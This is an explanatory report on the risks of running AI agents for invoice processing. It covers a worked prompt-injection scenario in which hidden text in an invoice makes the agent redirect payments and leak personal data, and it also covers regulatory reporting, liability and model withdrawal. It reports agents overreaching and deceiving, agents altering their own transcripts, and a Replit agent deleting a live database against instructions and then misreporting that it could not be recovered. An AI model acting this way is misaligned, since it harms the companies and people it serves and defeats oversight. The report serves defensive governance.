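OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* calls it the company's "go-to model for everyday work", and by most measures it was an improvement. Artificial Analysis found it gained two points on the firm's general index. But it scored 14 points lower than GPT-6.1 Sol on SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA, part of the firm's index for coding agents, because it was more likely to leave key facts out of its answers.

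That benchmark does not cover invoices, and the manufacturer might notice no difference. But an agent that leaves out key facts could tell a clerk that a payment matches its order without mentioning that the supplier is new, and a company that read only the headline score would have had no reason to check for such omissions.

Guessing can also change with a new version. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% in November looks like a partial reversal, although the firm may have revised the test in between.

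Like the bank, the manufacturer can catch such changes by comparing the two versions on old invoices, ideally a fixed set of perhaps 500 that includes difficult and hostile ones. Staff should read every case where the two versions disagree, because the total score doesn't show how serious the mistakes are. If the old version sent ten good invoices to a clerk unnecessarily and the new one paid ten bad ones, each made ten mistakes, but the new version is much worse.

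They should also rerun the set after the manufacturer's own changes, such as new instructions or a tool for sending email. These changes may happen more often than model updates, and no vendor will send a notice about them.

### Tools that nobody approved

A clerk who finds the official agent slow may forward invoices to a personal agent. None of the controls described so far would apply to that agent. The manufacturer would not know which model the agent used, what data it kept, or what else it could reach through the clerk's accounts.

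Personal agents have become easy to get. Meta's Muse, released in September 2026, passed four million users within weeks, according to Matias and Zhang. That figure doesn't show how many people use such agents for work, or how many do so without permission. A company would have trouble counting these users among its own staff, because those without permission have an obvious reason not to mention it.

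Blocking known services on the company network helps a little, but staff can still reach them on their phones. Requiring IT approval before outside applications can connect to company mailboxes and records is more useful, because an agent without access can do much less. The company can also ask staff which tools they use and promise not to punish them for their answers. If half the accounts department uses a different tool, the approved agent probably needs fixing.

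### Before the agent goes live, and afterwards

A sensible start is to run the agent for a month without letting it pay anyone. Clerks process invoices as usual, and the IT staff compare the agent's proposed payments with the clerks'. A month's 4,000 invoices give a fairly good view of common errors. If the agent skipped a check in 0.8% of cases, the staff would have a 95% chance of seeing this at least once in about 373 invoices, or roughly two days' work.

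Real fraud is too rare to test the agent on, so someone has to write convincing forgeries for the trial. Afterward, the agent can schedule small payments to established suppliers, and the company can raise the limits as its record grows.

Once the agent is live, the clerk's approval is only as reliable as the information the clerk sees. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 25 cases with elements of both overreach and deception, and five in which an agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. The approval screen should therefore show the original invoice and purchase order, not just the agent's account of them. The company can slip in a few false invoices each month to check whether clerks still read what they approve.

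METR also reports that no agent in these cases effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. But the collection leaves out any incidents that nobody noticed, and OpenAI's agents altered some of their own transcripts during the Hugging Face breach. The manufacturer should keep its logs where the agent can't write to them, and use ordinary code to compare each day's bank file with the purchase orders.

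### Does the deployer know best?

These gaps are arguably not a fault in the frontier rules, which legislators wrote to address catastrophes. An agency that also had to read reports of duplicate payments would have less time for reports of stolen model weights. The manufacturer knows its suppliers, limits and clerks far better than the model's developer does. It also loses the money if the agent fails, so it has a strong reason to be careful.

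This reply is right about most of the agent. The manufacturer controls every part in the first table except the model, and the cheapest controls (a read-only account, a daily total, bank details from the supplier file) require no knowledge of how the model works. A developer that tried to test every customer's permissions would do it badly and would charge customers for the testing.

It works less well for the model itself. Suppose the manufacturer's log shows that the agent skipped the purchase order in three of 1,000 cases. The staff still can't see why. The model's full reasoning might explain it, but vendors of closed models often keep that hidden. The European Commission lists hidden reasoning among the things a provider might monitor because outsiders can't. The staff also can't test how much of the agent's good behaviour depends on the safeguards by running a version without them,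 which the Code reserves for evaluators the provider has selected. They can add a check for this fault, but the same cause may produce another one elsewhere.

A single company also cannot see a pattern across many companies. If a fraudster hides the same sentence in invoices to 50 manufacturers, each manufacturer has only one odd invoice. The vendor might notice the similarity if it is allowed to look at customers' data, but the developer of an open-weight model running on customers' own computers sees none of that data. For this reason, Matias and Zhang argue that incident reporting should cover the whole chain of companies that deploy a model.

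A manufacturer that bought its agent from a software firm would be even worse off. It might not be able to read the agent's instructions, choose its model or hold back an update, so the manufacturer's knowledge of its own context would be of limited use. Small companies may also have nobody assigned to apply that knowledge.

So it seems reasonable to make the manufacturer responsible for the invoice agent, as long as the vendor shares the relevant information it already has. A vendor that tests for hidden instructions could tell business customers how often the attacks succeeded, on which version, with which tools, and after how many attempts. These details would also help attackers, which is a reason to share them in confidence. The overall success rates reveal much less, and PromptArmor already publishes its own.

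## What happens when a deployed model fails or is withdrawn inside a company?

The manufacturer is a US-listed machinery maker, and its German subsidiary runs its invoice agent. Suppose the agent went live in its first version, which had permission to edit supplier records, pay any bank account and send email. One evening a fraudster sends an invoice with an instruction hidden in white text. The agent follows the instruction, pays out €400,000 and emails personal data on 12,000 people to a stranger.

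| Time | Event | Who knows by then |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 4 March 2027, 18:40 | The invoice arrives and the agent reads it | Nobody; the accounts office has closed |
| 18:42 | The agent replaces a real supplier's bank details with the fraudster's | Nobody; the database records the change but sends no alert |
| 18:45–19:30 | The agent makes 50 instant payments of €8,000, each below the approval limit | Possibly the bank |
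| 19:35 | The agent emails out spreadsheets of names, addresses and bank details | Nobody; the mail filter's alert waits in an IT queue |
| Friday 5 March, 10:20 | The bank's fraud team phones about 50 payments to one new account | The treasurer |
| 10:45 | An IT manager disables the agent's account | Treasury and IT |
| 14:00 | A security analyst opens the mail alert and confirms which data left | Treasury, IT and security |

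The payments went unnoticed for almost 16 hours, and stopping the agent then took another 25 minutes. Few people could have stopped it. The clerk who approves large payments can't turn it off. The model's vendor could cut off access, but it doesn't know anything is wrong. The IT manager can stop the software or disable the account, and disabling the account is safer because it also blocks any copy of the agent still running. Neither step cancels payments already waiting at the bank, so someone has to phone the bank as well. IT should also copy the logs before anyone repairs or reinstalls the agent.

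### Who must be told, and by when?

The company's duties come mostly from laws that don't mention AI. The main ones are the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its NIS2 directive on cybersecurity, its DORA regulation on the digital resilience of financial firms, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) disclosure rules.

| Rule | Does it apply here? | Deadline | Who hears |
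|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, notice to the regulator | Yes | 72 hours after the company becomes aware: Monday 8 March, 14:00 | Data protection authority |
| GDPR, notice to individuals | Probably, since leaked bank details create a high risk | Without undue delay | The 12,000 people |
| NIS2 | Yes, if the incident is "significant" | Early warning in 24 hours (Saturday, 10:45), fuller notice in 72, final report a month after that | National cybersecurity authority |
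| DORA | No, but it would for a bank | 4 hours after classifying the incident as major, and at most 24 after becoming aware of it | Financial supervisor |
| SEC Form 8-K | Only if the incident is material to investors | Four business days after the company decides that it is | The public |
| AI Act, Article 26(5) | No | Immediately, from December 2027 at the earliest | The system's provider, then the authorities |
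| AI Act, Article 73 | No | 2 to 15 days, for providers of high-risk systems | National authorities |

These deadlines start at different times. The company knew about the fraud at 10:45 but confirmed the data leak only at 14:00. A data protection authority would normally allow a short investigation before treating the company as aware, though it might well ask why the alert went unread overnight. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to extend the GDPR deadline to 96 hours and require notification only for high-risk breaches, which would probably still include this one.

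NIS2 is less clear about which incidents count as significant. An incident is significant if it causes, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss. For cloud companies and some other digital businesses, an EU regulation sets the financial threshold at €500,000 or 5% of annual turnover, whichever is lower, but machinery makers have no such figure. Since the company has a day to decide, it would be prudent to send the early warning.

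The company might never have to file with the SEC, because the deadline runs only from a decision that the incident is material. If the group has annual sales of €200 million, the loss is 0.2% of sales. But materiality also depends on matters such as reputation and likely lawsuits, and the company can't unreasonably delay deciding. If it decided on Wednesday 10 March that the incident was material, the filing would be due on Tuesday 16 March. Any US residents among the 12,000 may also be entitled to notice under state data-breach laws. New York and California both allow 30 days to send it.

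#### The AI Act dates

Article 26(5) will require a deployer that identifies a serious incident in a high-risk system to tell the provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the national authority. Article 73 requires the provider to report to that authority. An invoice agent is probably not high-risk, so neither article would apply to the manufacturer.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, postponed Article 26 but not Article 73. Article 73 formally began to apply on 2 August 2026, under the amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, but it has little to apply to yet because the rules that classify systems as high-risk start only in December 2027. The guidance on Article 73 is still a draft, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank.

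The Omnibus also keeps a grace period for older systems. A private bank that put a loan-scoring agent into service in November 2027 would stay outside the high-risk rules until it changed the design significantly. It is unclear whether replacing the agent's underlying model would count as such a change.

### When might the model's developer have to report?

The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois would probably not require anyone to file a report. The manufacturer is not a frontier developer, nobody was hurt, the loss is far below $1 billion, and the model followed a fraudster's instructions rather than deceiving its developer.

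The answer is less clear in the EU. If the model counts as a systemic-risk model and its developer has signed the Code of Practice, the developer must report a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, which include data protection. The developer could argue that the customer's careless permissions caused the leak, but the Code covers harm that a model led to indirectly, so reporting seems safer. If the manufacturer told the developer on Tuesday 9 March, the report would be due by 24 March.

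The Code doesn't require the manufacturer to tell the developer, so the developer might never find out. If the developer heard from several customers affected by the same hidden sentence, it could group the incidents in one report, as act legal explains, provided it met the deadline for the earliest incident.

### Who holds the evidence?

The company needs to know what the agent did and why, but no one organisation has all the records.

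| Record | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| The invoice, including the hidden text | The company |
| What the software sent to the model, and the model's replies | The company, if its software logs them; the vendor, for a limited time |
| The model's full reasoning | The vendor, if it keeps it |
| Alerts from the vendor's misuse filters | The vendor |
| Changes to supplier records, and outgoing email | The company |
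| Payments | The company and its bank |

The vendor's copy of a customer's data may not last. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a requirement to retain customers' data from that model for 30 days so that the company can investigate attempts to bypass its safeguards. It acknowledges that the policy has real downsides for Anthropic's relationship with customers. Businesses have good reasons to want their data deleted sooner, but a company that discovers a fraud after six weeks may find that the vendor has no data left.

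#### Model fault or configuration fault?

The company can send the same invoice through a safe copy of the agent, but a few replays may miss the failure because a model can respond differently each time. If this model follows the hidden instruction in 4% of runs, ten replays have about a 66% chance of showing nothing wrong. The company would need about 74 replays for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. Each replay would also need the same model version, instructions and supplier records as on the night of the failure.

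Even a successful replay wouldn't settle who was at fault. The model followed an instruction it should have ignored, the company's software passed on text that no clerk could see, and the account let the agent act on it. Fixing any one of these would have prevented the loss, so the vendor can truthfully blame the permissions and the manufacturer the model. A more useful replay changes one part at a time, such as the model. If five other models also obey the hidden instruction in the invoice, changing vendors won't help much.

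### Who pays for the loss?

If a fraudster tricks a company's AI agent into making payments, the fraudster should bear the loss, but the money has probably been moved. The bank will argue that the company authorised the payments, since they came through its own account. The liability caps common in standard contracts would limit a claim against the vendor. The company's crime insurance may cover losses when a fraudster deceives an employee, but the insurer might dispute whether that includes deceiving an AI agent.

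Legislation does not help the manufacturer much. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, but it compensates individuals, not businesses that lose money. The Commission dropped a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. The 12,000 people can seek compensation from the manufacturer under the GDPR, even if the model was the main cause. The manufacturer could try to recover part of that from the vendor, but it would need the evidence described above.

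### Must the vendor warn its other customers?

A vendor usually doesn't have to warn its other customers when one customer discovers a flaw in its model. Under the GDPR, a vendor that processes personal data for a customer must tell that customer about a breach of the customer's data. But if a manufacturer tells the vendor that a certain hidden sentence makes the model send payments, this duty doesn't yet extend to the vendor's other customers, because their data hasn't been breached. Under the Code, the developer must send its report to the AI Office but doesn't have to send customers a copy.

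The EU's Cyber Resilience Act probably comes closest to a duty to warn. Since September 2026, makers of software products have had to tell affected users about vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. The act mostly leaves out services that customers reach over the internet, which is how most companies use frontier models. It is also debatable whether a model's tendency to follow hidden instructions is a "vulnerability", since no vendor can remove it completely.

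Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, first heard directly from its vendors about a data breach six days after the theft, according to the account it published on 2 September 2025. Attackers had stolen credentials from Salesloft, whose Drift chatbot was connected to Cloudflare's customer-support records in Salesforce. On 17 August they copied the text of support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the record of the export job. Salesloft cut Drift's connections to Salesforce for all its customers on 20 August, but Salesloft and Salesforce did not notify Cloudflare until 23 August. Cloudflare found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen text and replaced them, and saw no sign that anyone had misused them.

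The weakness in that case was in the chatbot's connection to other systems, not in its model, and no system card would cover that connection. Cloudflare could still reconstruct the theft because the attackers' deletion left other logs intact.

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a business community for software companies, described on social media how a coding agent from Replit had deleted his live database after he instructed it to change nothing. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives. Lemkin noticed the deletion while he was still working with the agent, which told him that the data couldn't be restored. He restored it anyway, so the lasting loss was mostly time and trust. Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would separate test databases from live ones. Both the cause and the fix largely concerned the agent's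 permissions. The agent's false statement about recovery was a separate fault that might have led a less persistent user to lose the data.

### When the vendor withdraws the model

An agent can also stop working because its model has been withdrawn. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most advanced models, which it had released three days earlier. The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

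The software developer Willison (2026) recorded when access ended, using a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The model answered just before 9:58 p.m. A minute later, the script received a "not found" error that recommended Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model. Customers had at most about four and a half hours after the order arrived before they lost access, at four o'clock on Saturday morning in Germany. An invoice agent with "Fable 5" written into its code would have received the same error for every invoice until someone changed the name.

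The US order had uneven effects. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some early testers of Mythos, including the security company Dragos and the network equipment maker Cisco, kept access to a preview version, while the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost its access. Forrester's *Total Recall* considers a substantial impact on businesses unlikely, because few of them had built anything important on models that were three days old. *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (McCann, 2026) describes Asian and European businesses as locked out of their AI infrastructure for 19 days with no recourse. That seems too strong as a general description, since Anthropic's other models kept working, but the same order a year after release could have stopped thousands of agents.

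#### The model that came back was different

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Customers who reached it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited longer. Mythos 5 had already returned for some US organisations after government approval on 26 June, while Anthropic was still negotiating access for its other partners.

The government had acted on a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks this technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Opus 4.8 answers those instead, and Anthropic notifies the user.

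Under that arrangement, an automated agent may use two models for one job. A company that tested only Fable 5 has not tested the combination. The company should log which model answered each request, or it won't be able to explain a mistake later.

The commercial terms had also changed. McCann reports that standard enterprise seats included no Fable 5 allowance, so the model would not work on accounts without paid usage credits. A customer's agent could therefore stay broken after the model officially returned.

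### What a fallback plan needs

DORA already requires banks to test their continuity plans and prepare exit strategies for technology suppliers that support critical functions, and NIS2 includes business continuity among its security measures. Neither law specifies what to do when a model becomes unavailable. Forrester recommends an inventory of every process that depends on a specific model, software that can redirect work to another model, and substitutes tested in advance. It also advises asking suppliers which models their products contain and whether they have fallbacks.

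The choice of substitute involves trade-offs:

- An older model from the same vendor is the easiest to switch to, and would have worked in June. It wouldn't help if the vendor's whole service failed.
- Another vendor's model protects against that, but may need different instructions and a full round of tests. If the vendor is also American, a broader order could stop both.
- An open-weight model on the company's own computers is the hardest for anyone else to switch off. The company then has to run and secure it, and it may be less capable.

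Forrester says switching to a non-US vendor is the wrong response because the move replaces one government's control with another's, but it suggests using such vendors as back-ups. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* raises the possibility of internal controls based on users' nationality. Such controls might let an American company keep a model available to some of its staff, but they would do little for the German subsidiary.

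An untested substitute model can be worse than having no substitute. Models differ widely in how often they obey hidden instructions, so switching models in an emergency could reopen the weakness that the fraudster used. The manufacturer should run its fixed set of old and hostile invoices through the substitute every few months and after every change to either model.

The company also needs a plan for working without any model. At 4,000 invoices a month, clerks would face about 190 each working day. If each took six minutes, that would be 19 hours of work a day, or two to three full-time people. The June suspension lasted 12 working days, long enough for a backlog of about 2,280 invoices to build up. The company could pay the urgent ones first and ask other suppliers to wait, as long as someone still knows how to process an invoice by hand.

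### What to agree and rehearse beforehand

A notice clause in the contract can require the vendor to warn the manufacturer about failures, which the law mostly does not. The clause could cover any failure that could cause unauthorised payments or data leaks in the version the manufacturer uses, and give the vendor 72 hours to report it after confirming it. If the clause also covered minor failures, the vendor would either refuse it or send so many notices that nobody read them. The manufacturer should keep the notices confidential.

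Such a clause would have achieved little in June. Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug* (2026) notes that most AI contracts let the vendor suspend service to comply with regulation, and Forrester warns that a vendor may be legally barred from giving notice. Companies can more realistically negotiate what follows a suspension, such as a refund, a right to leave the contract, and continued access to an older model at a fixed price.

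Shared logs are fairly easy to arrange. The error message that Willison published included an identification number for the request. If the manufacturer stores that number with each invoice, it can ask the vendor for the matching records, and the contract can require the vendor to preserve them once the customer reports an incident. The stored text will contain personal data that a thief could steal, so the company should restrict who can read it and delete it on a schedule. Deletion will leave some old incidents without a full explanation.

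The company should also rehearse a shutdown, preferably outside office hours. Staff need to disable the account, call the bank, save the logs and start the manual process, with written instructions in case the IT manager is on holiday. A drill that begins with an announcement tests only the last 25 minutes of the March incident. To test whether staff would notice a problem during the 16 hours before that, one manager can send the agent a harmless hidden instruction on a Thursday evening, without telling anyone else, and see who reports it.
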